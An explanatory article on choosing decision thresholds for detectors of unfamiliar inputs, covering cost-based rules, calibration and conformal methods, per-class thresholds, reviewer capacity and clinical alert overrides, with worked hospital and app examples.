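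Checking a random sample of inputs can reduce uncertainty about the base rate. If 10 of 1,000 sampled inputs are unfamiliar, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A twofold error in the base rate moves the toy detector's threshold by only 0.35.

Costs are harder to sample than base rates. Drummond and Holte (2006) note that researchers in cost-sensitive learning have preferred to judge classifiers by their expected cost under a range of cost tables. A team can judge candidate thresholds the same way and choose one that performs acceptably across all the costs it considers plausible.

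### Applying the rule to a real score

A real detector's score is rarely a likelihood ratio, so its developers can't insert it directly into the formula. If they have measured the detector's curve, they can calculate the avoidable cost at each threshold and pick the threshold where that cost is lowest.

Feng and colleagues' safety monitor with the Mahalanobis distance was measured at three thresholds, with false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. With the app's costs and a base rate of 1%, the avoidable cost per 10,000 conversations would be about $35, $33 and $32, so the 2% threshold would be cheapest. At a base rate of 0.1%, the costs would be about $6, $8 and $12. Never flagging would cost $5, so none of these thresholds would be worth using.

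Some detectors output a probability. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, says that the default cut-off of 0.5 is most likely not optimal. The probability may also need correcting before it is used with the formula, because it reflects the base rate in the training data. Elkan derived the correction for a change in base rate, assuming that nothing else about the inputs has changed. In terms of odds, it divides the detector's output by the old base-rate odds and multiplies the result by the new ones.

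Suppose developers trained a detector on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar photos, and it gives a new photo a 90% probability of being unfamiliar, or odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, those odds fall to 1 to 11, a probability of 8%. The app needs odds of at least 1 to 10 before a flag is worthwhile, so it should let this photo through.

Even after this correction, the probabilities may be wrong. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of an input as independent. They tend to rank inputs correctly but produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so he recommends finding the best cut-off by experiment. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a detector, that could mean one threshold for scans labelled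 "Alzheimer's disease" and another for those labelled "cognitively normal".

### Why most flags are false

In both worked cases most flags are false alarms, because familiar inputs are so much more common than unfamiliar ones. The table shows what a reviewer would receive at different base rates with the toy detector's threshold at 1.64 (5% false alarms and 36% misses):

| Base rate | Correct flags per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Flag precision |
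|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,194 | 250 | 93% |
| 10% | 639 | 450 | 59% |
| 1% | 64 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 1.3% |

Catching more unfamiliar inputs improves flag precision only slightly when such inputs are rare. Suppose unfamiliar scores had a mean of 4 instead of 2, so that the detector caught 99% of unfamiliar inputs at the same threshold. At a base rate of 1%, flag precision would rise only from 11% to 17%. Even if the detector caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs in 10,000, it would still raise 495 false alarms.

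Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. At a threshold of 3.09, the better detector would have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would still catch 82% of unfamiliar inputs, and 89% of its flags would be right. At a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate must be below about 1% for most flags to be right.

A threshold can be right even when flag precision is low. In Case A, each correct flag saves $5,000 and comes with about 32 false alarms, which cost about $630 in total. To make half of its flags correct, the hospital would have to raise the threshold to about 2.9, where the toy detector misses 82% of unfamiliar scans. The hospital's avoidable cost would then more than quadruple, to about $408,000 per 10,000 scans.

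Flag precision is also an average over all flags, while the threshold depends on precision among the inputs that score just above it. In Case B, 22% of all flags are correct, but among inputs just above the threshold the figure is 9%, the break-even point. Lowering the threshold would add flags that cost more than they save, even though overall precision is well above 9%.

### When nobody can agree on the prices

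Franc, Prusa and Paplham concede that costs are hard to set in practice, because the losses often come in different units. A hospital may know how many minutes a review takes but have no accepted way to compare those minutes with an undiagnosed stroke. They offer two alternatives that use limits instead of costs.

One method sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a maximum miss rate, then selects the rule within both limits that has the lowest error on the familiar inputs it accepts. The other method keeps the false-alarm limit but replaces the miss-rate limit with a minimum share of accepted inputs that must be familiar. This requires knowing the base rate of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the hospital wants at least 99.9% of accepted scans to be familiar and allows a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a base rate of 1%, it can tolerate a miss rate of about 9.5%, but at a base rate of 0.1%, it could miss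 almost all unfamiliar scans and still meet its target.

The cost-based model and both limit-based models have different aims but lead to the same kind of rule. Each rule adds the expected loss on a familiar input to a multiple of the likelihood ratio and compares the sum with a threshold. The costs determine the multiple and the threshold in the cost-based model, and the limits determine them in the other two.

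Limiting the rate of flagging suits systems that can handle only so many flagged inputs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies cases where nobody can put a precise cost on declining to answer, but declined inputs can only be processed at a limited rate. A limit on the false-alarm rate is also easier to test than a cost, and it doesn't require a base rate.

In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues limit one kind of error for similar reasons. Their system discards uncertain detections of objects such as cars and pedestrians. It may discard a correct detection, which leaves an object unnoticed, or keep a false one. They consider the costs of these errors too hard to define, so a user sets a "budget" for one error and an algorithm minimises the other. They suggest that safety regulations or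 backup systems might justify a budget of 1% for undetected objects in driving.

Another of their examples shows the weakness of this approach. In it, the human body might tolerate the result of mistaking 5% of poisonous mushrooms for edible ones. But the number someone eats depends on how many poisonous mushrooms were in the basket. They would eat one if there were 20 and ten if there were 200. A limit on the error rate limits the harm only if the base rate also stays within known bounds.

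Any limit on the false-alarm rate also implies a ratio between what a correct flag saves and what a false alarm costs. At a base rate of 1%, a 5% limit for the toy detector gives the lowest-cost threshold only if that ratio is about 27. At a base rate of 0.1%, the ratio would have to be about 275. The hospital's ratio is 250 and the app's is 10, so a 5% false-alarm rate suits neither at a base rate of 1%. It would double the hospital's avoidable cost and raise the app's by about a fifth.

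Two limits can also conflict, so Franc and colleagues recommend checking the measured curve first to find limits that the detector can meet.

Minimising cost works best where errors are frequent, individually small and easy to compare, as in the app. A limit makes more sense where the number of reviewers or a safety rule already imposes one. Even then, calculating the trade-off between errors that the limit implies is useful. If a hospital learns that its limit treats one missed stroke as equivalent to 27 unnecessary reviews, its doctors can probably say whether 27 is too low, even if they would never have agreed on a dollar figure.

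### Unfamiliar inputs or likely mistakes?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the purpose of a flag is to stop a wrong answer, so unfamiliarity shouldn't be the target. A model can be wrong on a familiar input and right on an unfamiliar one, so they propose judging detectors by how many of the model's errors they catch.

They tested how much difference this makes by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which is easy when the correct labels are known. They used two networks and three collections of familiar images, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images. In a third of the tests, the model had no label for what the unfamiliar images showed. In most of these, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images.

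The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends on the base rate of those inputs, and it can be much larger at realistic base rates. One network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. If 1% of its inputs showed objects from outside its ten classes, then in every 10,000 inputs it would make about 624 errors on familiar photographs and 100 on unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only those 100, or about 14% of the errors.

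The other tests used familiar objects in altered images, including blurred or brightened photos and images with small changes designed to fool the network. The perfect detector also flagged many images that the network classified correctly. At one level of added brightness, the network was still right on 80% of the photos. Guérin and colleagues ask whether such photos should count as unfamiliar, and note that no brightness level is an obvious cutoff. The rare European traffic sign poses the opposite problem, because it counts as familiar but the model may well misread it.

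The choice of target can also affect which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, and the one that caught the largest share of the model's errors didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar images.

The term *r* in the cost formula partly addresses this objection. Suppose a wrong label on a familiar scan costs the hospital's patients $1,000 on average. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong on a particular scan, *r* is $10, and the threshold on the toy detector's score falls from 0.54 to 0.19. If the chance is 2%, *r* equals the $20 cost of a review, and any sign of unfamiliarity justifies a flag. Above 2%, the scan needs a flag even if it is certainly familiar. Setting *r* to zero, as in both worked cases, is reasonable only when mistakes on familiar inputs are rare, cheap or caught by another check.

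To use *r*, a system needs two scores for each input, one for how unfamiliar it is and one for how likely the model is to be wrong if it is familiar. Franc and colleagues tested this combination on artificial data, with three overlapping classes and unfamiliar inputs concentrated at the centre of one of them. They allowed at most 30% false alarms and 20% misses. With the best possible unfamiliarity score alone, the error rate on accepted familiar inputs was 15.7%. Combining that score with the model's expected error reduced the rate to 13.3%. The expected error alone couldn't meet the limits, because it was low where the unfamiliar inputs lay.

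On real images, the gain from combining the two scores was often small. One test used CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and a similar collection with different classes as the unfamiliar one. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the error rate on accepted familiar images was 0.676% with a score based on the highest class probability, 0.665% with one based on distance to training examples, and 0.652% with the two combined. These networks already made few mistakes on familiar images, so there were few for the second score to remove.

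The formula still treats every unfamiliar input as equally dangerous, so a team has to correct for this when it sets e₂. If the model is right on 80% of brightened photos, the average cost of letting one through is a fifth of the cost of a wrong answer. Using the full cost would make people retake photos of dogs the app had already identified correctly. Where several kinds of unfamiliar input are common, the team needs a separate base rate, likelihood ratio and saving for each kind, and then adds up the expected savings.

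Estimating *r* is also difficult, because it usually comes from the same class probabilities, which can be high even when the model is wrong. The team can check the estimate on labelled familiar data by counting how often the model errs at each level of confidence. Guérin and colleagues also suggest leaving misclassified examples out of the data that represent normal inputs, both when building a detector and when choosing its threshold. They tested the first part of this advice on a simple detector that needs no threshold. With misclassified images removed from its training data, the detector caught an average of 77% of the model's errors, up from 75%, and about 68% of its flags still marked real errors.

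## Setting the threshold without examples of unfamiliar inputs

Calculating a threshold from the consequences of each kind of error requires an estimate of how unfamiliar inputs score. Most teams have few or no examples of such inputs, and researchers often use whatever dataset is available instead. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) object in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that such a dataset may be hard to obtain and may not resemble what the detector later receives. The usual alternative is to set the threshold using only familiar inputs.

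### Cutting at a quantile

The team scores a calibration set, which consists of familiar inputs held back from training, and chooses a false-alarm budget, the largest share of familiar inputs it is willing to flag. With 1,000 scans and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Training examples are unsuitable for calibration because a network usually fits them more closely than new inputs, which would make their scores, and therefore the threshold, too low.

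Another 1,000 scans would have produced a different tenth-highest score, so the true false-alarm rate is rarely exactly 1%. For each calibration input, consider the share of all familiar inputs that would score higher. If the inputs are independent and ties are negligible, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The true false-alarm rate of a threshold at the *k*-th highest of *n* scores is then the *k*-th smallest of *n* such random numbers, which follows a known distribution:

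true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the mean false-alarm rate is just under 1%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.48% to 1.70%. Even if the hospital follows the procedure correctly, it might get 48 false alarms or 170 over 10,000 familiar scans.

| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Budget | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest score | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.37% |
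| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1% | 0.48% to 1.70% |
| 1,000 | 50th highest | 5% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 10th highest | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 1% | 0.81% to 1.20% |

The relative error is roughly 1/√*k*, or 32% for *k* = 10 and 10% for *k* = 100. A budget one-tenth as large therefore needs ten times as many calibration inputs for the same relative precision.

Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) left a tight false-alarm budget out of *FEND* because they had too little data. Their system helps an automated phone agent decide whether a person or a machine has answered its call. Recordings of people are the familiar inputs, so a false alarm means treating a person as a machine. For a detector that looked for synthetic speech in the sound of the call, they set thresholds on 881 human clips and tested them on 1,324 others. They reported budgets of 1%, 2% and 5% but not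 0.5%, which would have allowed only about six false alarms in the test. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 1%. They estimate that a tighter budget would require ten times as many human recordings.

The thresholds that Kumar and colleagues did report produced false-alarm rates of 1.06%, 1.74% and 3.25%. They describe all three as within a point of the budget, but the last is 1.75 points below it. Sampling error in the two sets of clips could be just large enough to explain that gap.

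A team that must not exceed its false-alarm limit can aim for a lower rate. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a threshold at the fifth-highest score gives at least 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no more than 1%. However, aiming lower increases misses. On the toy detector, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the miss rate from 63% to 72%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) recommends a similar margin for published benchmark results, with a tolerance that the user chooses. The corrected false-alarm rate is more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

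### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference is a family of methods that turn any model's scores into statements with a proven error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to the detection of unusual inputs. For each new input, the detector counts how many of the *n* calibration scores are at least as high as the new one and computes:

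p = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The system flags the input when *p* is no larger than the false-alarm budget. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a budget of 1%, this rule flags exactly the inputs that score above the tenth-highest calibration score, so it is equivalent to the quantile cut.

The new form makes the guarantee easy to prove. If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when all the scores are ranked together, so its chance of landing in the top 1% is at most 1%. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

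The method requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. A new scanner at the hospital, or any other drift in the inputs after calibration, would violate this. A calibration set drawn only from daytime patients would also violate it if the system runs at night too. Repeated scans of the same people cause a subtler problem. Because 1,000 scans of 100 patients carry less information than 1,000 scans of different patients, the true interval is wider than the one the Beta formula gives.

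The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. A hospital has only one, and if that set is unlucky, the hospital's false-alarm rate will stay too high for as long as it keeps the threshold. Bates and colleagues therefore developed adjusted p-values that keep the false-alarm rate within the budget at every threshold at once, with a confidence level the team chooses in advance. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%. It also raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.46%, so a team with a budget below 0.46% would flag nothing.

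When inputs arrive in batches, the team can also use p-values to keep the expected share of false flags at or below a chosen level *q*, without knowing the base rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the last position *i* at which the p-value is at most *i* × *q* / *m*, and flags everything up to that position. Bates and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. The expected share is again an average over calibration sets, and a batch with no flags counts as having no false ones.

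A limit like this could help a reviewer who stops trusting flags that are mostly wrong. It would work badly for the Alzheimer's hospital, which would miss most unfamiliar scans if even half of its flags had to be correct.

None of these guarantees limits how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses. A detector that gave every input a random number would satisfy them all, and at a 1% false-alarm budget it would miss 99% of unfamiliar inputs. The synthetic-speech detector in *FEND* had almost exactly the planned false-alarm rate at the 1% budget, but it caught none of the 257 synthetic clips. At the 5% budget it caught one.

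### When the average conceals a group

A target false-alarm rate applies to familiar inputs as a whole, but the false alarms may fall mostly on a few kinds of input. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared a single threshold with a separate one for each class the model can predict. Both had a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The results below are for a score based on the highest raw number the network computes before the softmax, and the misses are averaged over many collections of unfamiliar images.

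| Familiar images | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, class-wise | Misses, one threshold | Misses, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8.8% | 5.1% | 39% | 42% |
| German traffic signs (43) | 24.1% | 6.7% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 16.2% | 6.1% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 27.1% | 10.0% | 57% | 65% |

In one study, a detector used a single threshold that flagged an average of 5% of familiar images. It flagged nearly a quarter of the familiar images in one class of traffic sign and none in another. A different detector in the study, set to the same average, flagged 99.2% of one class, so a car using it would treat an ordinary sign of that class as unfamiliar almost every time.

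Class-wise thresholds reduced these differences, and their effect on misses varied. The published improvement is probably overstated. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rates under class-wise thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across classes. With 1,000 fresh images per class, chance alone would produce about 0.7 points, so the rates were probably measured on the same images that were used to set the thresholds.

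Guarrera and colleagues were mainly concerned with label shift, a change in how common each class is. Suppose the sign with a 24.1% false-alarm rate makes up 1% of all signs in the calibration data and 10% on a new route. The overall false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 6.7%, even though every sign looks the same as before. An attacker could also send many inputs from such a class to hide the correct flags among false alarms. If each class has its own threshold, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the overall rate stays at 5% whatever the mix of classes.

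This approach is less reliable for rare classes, as Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 calibration images of a sign, a 5% limit on false alarms puts the threshold at the highest of their scores, and the 95% interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from 0.1% to 17%. Pooling that sign with others that have similar scores may give a better threshold than setting one for that sign alone.

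The same problem arises with groups of users, and setting a threshold for each predicted class doesn't solve it. If 1% of a service's harmless conversations were in Swahili, Feng and colleagues' safety monitor would flag nearly all of them, but its overall false-alarm rate would still be just under 2%. A team that checked only the average could approve a system that Swahili speakers can hardly use. Kumar and colleagues warn that accented speech and poor phone lines may be especially prone to errors. They could not measure error rates by group of speakers, and they say these must be measured before wide deployment.

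If the system can identify an input's group when it arrives, such as by language or scanner model, it can use a separate threshold for each group. Otherwise, a single threshold has to be high enough for the group with the highest false alarm rate, which means a higher miss rate for everyone else. Suppose one group's familiar inputs have a mean score of 0.5 on the toy detector instead of 0. The threshold of 1.64, which normally gives a 5% false alarm rate, gives that group 13%. Reducing its rate to 5% requires a threshold of 2.14, which raises the miss rate from 36% to 56%.

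### Substitutes for unfamiliar data

Familiar inputs alone can't show how many unfamiliar inputs a threshold will miss, so teams look for stand-ins. The easiest to obtain are familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, found the threshold that best separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from misclassified ones, then used it to detect images from other collections.

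They tried this with the highest class probability and with their own confidence score. To produce that score, they gave the network an extra output that controls how much of the correct answer the training procedure mixes into each prediction. A penalty discourages this help, so the network learns to output a low score mainly when its prediction would otherwise be wrong.

DeVries and Taylor measured the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. With the highest class probability, this average was 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points higher for the substitute threshold than for thresholds tuned on real unfamiliar images. With the learned confidence, it was 0.9 to 1.8 points higher, though the learned confidence had a lower error to begin with. The substitute threshold flagged more inputs than the best threshold in every test, so they call it conservative.

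That result depends on the model being no more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on its own mistakes. The Alzheimer's classifier was about as confident on stroke scans as on familiar ones, so a threshold tuned on its mistakes could still fail to flag most stroke scans. An accurate model also makes few mistakes to tune the threshold on. For example, an error rate of 3.5% on 10,000 held-out images gives 350 mistakes.

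The method is nevertheless used in practice. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) applies it to a model that predicts the quality of arc welds, choosing the threshold that best separates correct predictions from errors on validation data. A threshold chosen this way flags likely mistakes rather than unfamiliar inputs, which may be what a factory wants.

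Synthetic corruptions, such as blur or extra brightness, are also easy to produce in any quantity. But the team chooses how strong they are, and therefore how easy they are to detect. A threshold that catches every heavily blurred scan may miss a slightly blurred one on which the model also fails.

Collected outliers, such as photographs from the internet, have a similar weakness, because the miss rate a team expects depends on which collection it picks. With a single threshold set to give 5% false alarms, one of the CIFAR-10 detectors that Guarrera and colleagues tested missed 9% of the images in a collection of cropped scenes and 62% in a collection of ordinary photographs.

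Mondal and colleagues propose tuning the detector using only the network's own training set. Their method consistently beat the simpler alternatives for detectors with many adjustable parameters and roughly matched them for detectors with few. A threshold is a single parameter, so their method may be no better than the alternatives for setting one.

### Do thresholds hold for unforeseen threats?

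Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of these substitutes in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* They built 24 detectors by combining three collections of familiar images, two networks and four scores. They tested each detector against nine threats: three collections of images from new classes, three corruptions (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three kinds of adversarial attack, which alter an image to fool the network. The detectors had to reject the network's wrong answers, whether or not the image was unfamiliar.

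For each of the 216 combinations of detector and threat, the threshold was chosen four times, each time on a different set of data, and then tested on new images of the familiar kind and new examples of that threat. The first set contained only familiar images, some classified correctly and some wrongly. The other three also included examples of the threat being tested, of the eight other threats, or of all nine.

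They also had to decide what "best" means. Their first choice was F1, a common average of precision and the share of errors caught. In 116 of 864 runs it set the threshold so low that the detector rejected every test image. They then rebalanced the data for F1 and added a second criterion, the g-mean. In terms of errors the detector should reject and correct answers it should accept, this is:

g-mean = √((1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate))

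Thresholds tuned on the familiar images and the actual threat did best. Adding the other eight threats made the thresholds worse. With those eight included, adding the actual threat no longer made a significant difference, apparently because so many other examples diluted its effect.

When the threat was unknown, setting the threshold with familiar images alone worked better than using a mixture of other threats. Thresholds tuned on familiar images with the g-mean did better on the g-mean than thresholds tuned on the mixture with F1, and the two did not differ significantly on F1. Dang and colleagues explain why the mixture failed using the example of one detector facing one adversarial attack. The mixture included heavily altered images that the network still classified correctly, and nearly invisible changes that fooled it. This spread out the scores for both right and wrong answers, so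 the threshold was too high under one criterion and too low under the other.

This is evidence against adding a random assortment of threats, but not against adding a well-chosen one. Dang and colleagues suggest that threats from a narrow category close to the expected one might work better, but they did not test this. Their statistics compare rankings across the 216 cases, so they show which approach tends to do better but not by how much. The images were also small and simple compared with those used in a hospital or a car.

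The study's "familiar only" method uses misclassified familiar images as examples to reject, much as DeVries and Taylor did, so it differs from the quantile cut. Dang and colleagues also tested the customary threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, and it did worse on both F1 and the g-mean.

Not every team should switch because of that comparison, since the g-mean gives the two error rates equal weight whatever the base rate or the costs. For the toy detector, it selects a threshold of 1, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. At that threshold and a base rate of 1%, the hospital's avoidable cost is about $111,000 per 10,000 scans, not far above the minimum of $94,400. The dog-breed app's avoidable cost is $86 per 10,000 photos, compared with $50 if it never flagged anything.

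The results also cast doubt on published tests in which researchers tune a detector on one part of a collection of unfamiliar inputs and test it on the rest. In those tests, the researchers know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input the detector will face. Dang and colleagues point out that a team with such examples would normally add them to the model's training data.

### Which error to fix first

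Some researchers start by limiting false alarms because a team can measure them without examples of unfamiliar inputs. Bomatter and colleagues prove that their detector stays within its false-alarm limit without using any unfamiliar data. They note that a poor model of the familiar data makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs but doesn't break this guarantee. Kumar and colleagues start with false alarms because these are the serious harm in their application, where the agent may hang up on a person. They treat the limit as a constraint and consider a detector unfit for use if it catches almost nothing within that limit.

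The argument for starting with misses is that a detector is meant to prevent them. A hospital that keeps false alarms to 1% but overlooks most strokes has controlled the less harmful error. If it has examples of a known danger, it can use the quantile method on their scores to limit misses instead of false alarms. With 100 stroke scans, a threshold just below the fifth-lowest score gives an expected miss rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.9%.

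The limit on misses holds only for strokes like those in the sample. To keep misses at 5%, the toy detector needs a threshold of 0.36, which flags 36% of familiar inputs. If scans of another disease have a mean score of 1 instead of 2, the same threshold misses 26% of them. A team can therefore exceed its limit on misses without knowing it when a new kind of unfamiliar input appears. A limit on false alarms fails only when the familiar inputs change, and the team can check for that with familiar data.

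When a team can't foresee the unfamiliar inputs, the false alarm rate is therefore the only error rate it can set in advance. The team should base that rate on how many flagged inputs the fallback can handle, and there is no special reason to use the 5% customary in research. If the hospital's radiologists can read 30% of familiar scans, a 5% limit leaves most of that capacity unused and raises the toy detector's miss rate to 36%, from 7% at a 30% limit.

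As a second check, the team measures the miss rate for each known danger at the threshold that the budget allows, using examples that it did not tune on. If the detector misses too many strokes, the team has to find more reviewers so that it can raise the budget, improve the detector, or stop using the system for patients who might have had a stroke. Dangers that nobody listed will show up only once the system is in use and reviewers' verdicts begin to provide examples of them.

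## When a flag goes to a human reviewer

When a person reviews flagged inputs for a high-impact decision, a false alarm costs much less than a miss. In case A, where a review costs $20 and catching an unfamiliar scan saves $5,000, the cheapest threshold is one that flags 30% of familiar scans.

That result depends on the reviewer having time to look at the flag, judging flagged inputs more accurately than the model does, and being able to act before harm occurs. A law that requires human oversight doesn't guarantee any of this.

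### More flags than anyone can read

Suppose case A is a hospital network that processes 10,000 scans a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar. At the lowest-cost threshold of 0.54, the toy detector flags about 2,930 familiar scans and 93 unfamiliar ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 500 hours, which is a full working day for 63 radiologists.

If the network has time for only 500 reviews a day, it has to raise the threshold to about 1.7:

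| | Enough reviewers | 500 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.54 | 1.70 |
| Reviews per day | 3,020 | 500 |
| Unfamiliar scans missed per day | 7 | 38 |
| Cost of reviews | $60,400 | $10,000 |
| Loss from misses, at $5,020 each | $36,000 | $192,400 |
| Total | $96,400 | $202,400 |

The limit saves about $50,000 a day in reviews and adds about $156,000 in losses. A scan just below the new threshold has a 4% chance of being unfamiliar, so reviewing it would cost $20 and prevent an expected loss of about $199. The network should look for more reviewers before it accepts the higher threshold, even if they cost several times as much as the current ones.

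If the hospital kept the low threshold without hiring anyone, the queue would grow by 2,520 scans a day, and after five days it would hold 25 days of work. A flagged stroke at the back of that queue counts as a correct flag in the detector's statistics, but the flag doesn't help the patient. Reading the highest-scoring scans first would reduce this harm, but it amounts to using a threshold of about 1.7 and leaving the flagged scans below it unread.

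If the average number of flags equals the reviewers' capacity, flags will exceed that capacity on about half of all days. If scans arrive independently, an average of 500 flags a day has a standard deviation of about 22. The network would need a threshold of about 1.75 to stay within 500 flags on all but about one day in 40, which would add two misses a day. Changes in the inputs can disrupt daily workloads much more than this random variation. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 British screening sites without influencing care, its thresholds needed recalibration because the data had shifted, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

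### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

So far, the radiologists have recognised every unfamiliar scan that the detector flagged. Suppose instead that they recognise only a share *a* of them, and that overlooking one costs the same $5,020 as a miss by the detector. The cost of a flagged unfamiliar scan is then

e₃ = 20 + (1 − a) × 5,020

and the saving from flagging it is

e₂ − e₃ = a × 5,020 − 20

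With *a* at 70%, the saving falls from $5,000 to $3,494, and the best threshold rises from 0.54 to about 0.72. At that threshold, the detector misses 10% of unfamiliar scans, and the radiologists overlook 30% of the 90% it flags. About 37% of unfamiliar scans therefore still lead to harm, compared with 7% when the reviewers were perfect.

Moving the threshold can't prevent much of this harm. At the old threshold, 35% of unfamiliar scans would lead to harm, and flagging every scan would lower that only to 30%. If the network flagged every scan but only 500 could be reviewed a day, the figure would be 57%. Training the reviewers would help far more than adjusting the detector, because at a threshold of 0.72, each ten-point gain in reviewer accuracy would protect another nine patients a day.

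Reviewers can also make familiar cases worse by overruling a correct answer. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 1% of the roughly 2,930 familiar scans in the daily queue sends about 29 people for unnecessary treatment or tests. Those errors belong in e₁, along with the reviewer's time.

Specialists are not always more accurate than the model. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics in Thailand. The software looked for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Measured against a separate panel of specialists, the software found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists who checked the images found 84.8%, with almost equal rates of false positives.

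These figures cover all the images, so the specialists may still have been better on those that a detector would flag. Ordinary reviewers might do worse than those in the study, however, because the people who usually grade images in Thailand's national programme are not retina specialists (Yuan and Lee, 2022, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*). A hospital can test its own reviewers by giving them a sample of flagged scans with known diagnoses and comparing their answers with the model's.

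Yuan and Lee also doubt that patients in poorer countries can always get treatment after a referral. If patients can't get treatment, even a perfect reviewer with plenty of time prevents little harm.

### What doctors do with frequent alerts

Hospitals have long used prescribing software that automatically flags dangerous doses and drug combinations for doctors. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

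A doctor may have a high override rate because of alert fatigue, in which someone who sees too many irrelevant warnings stops reading them carefully. The rate could be just as high for a doctor who read every warning and correctly rejected the false ones. People often assume the cause is alert fatigue, but someone has to check the overrides to tell the two apart.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined software that warns prescribers about drug interactions at a large teaching hospital. Between 2019 and 2021, the software raised 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. If the reviewed overrides were typical and all the accepted alerts were useful, about 15% of the alerts were useful, and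 prescribers overrode roughly a fifth of the useful ones.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended, though giving these reasons doesn't show that they did so.

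Some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where staff had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 32% of these 496 decisions inappropriate. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the figure for all prescribers is probably lower.

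The teaching hospital's data suggest a way to reduce alerts without raising the threshold for everything. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of its alerts. The software also searched over too broad a time interval and ignored details such as a patient's heart readings. A more precise rule for that combination could remove up to half of the alerts without changing the others. A team that uses a detector of unfamiliar inputs can check whether its false alarms are similarly concentrated by counting them for each scanner, clinic or language.

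### Rare targets and trusted answers

Reviewers also tend to miss things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

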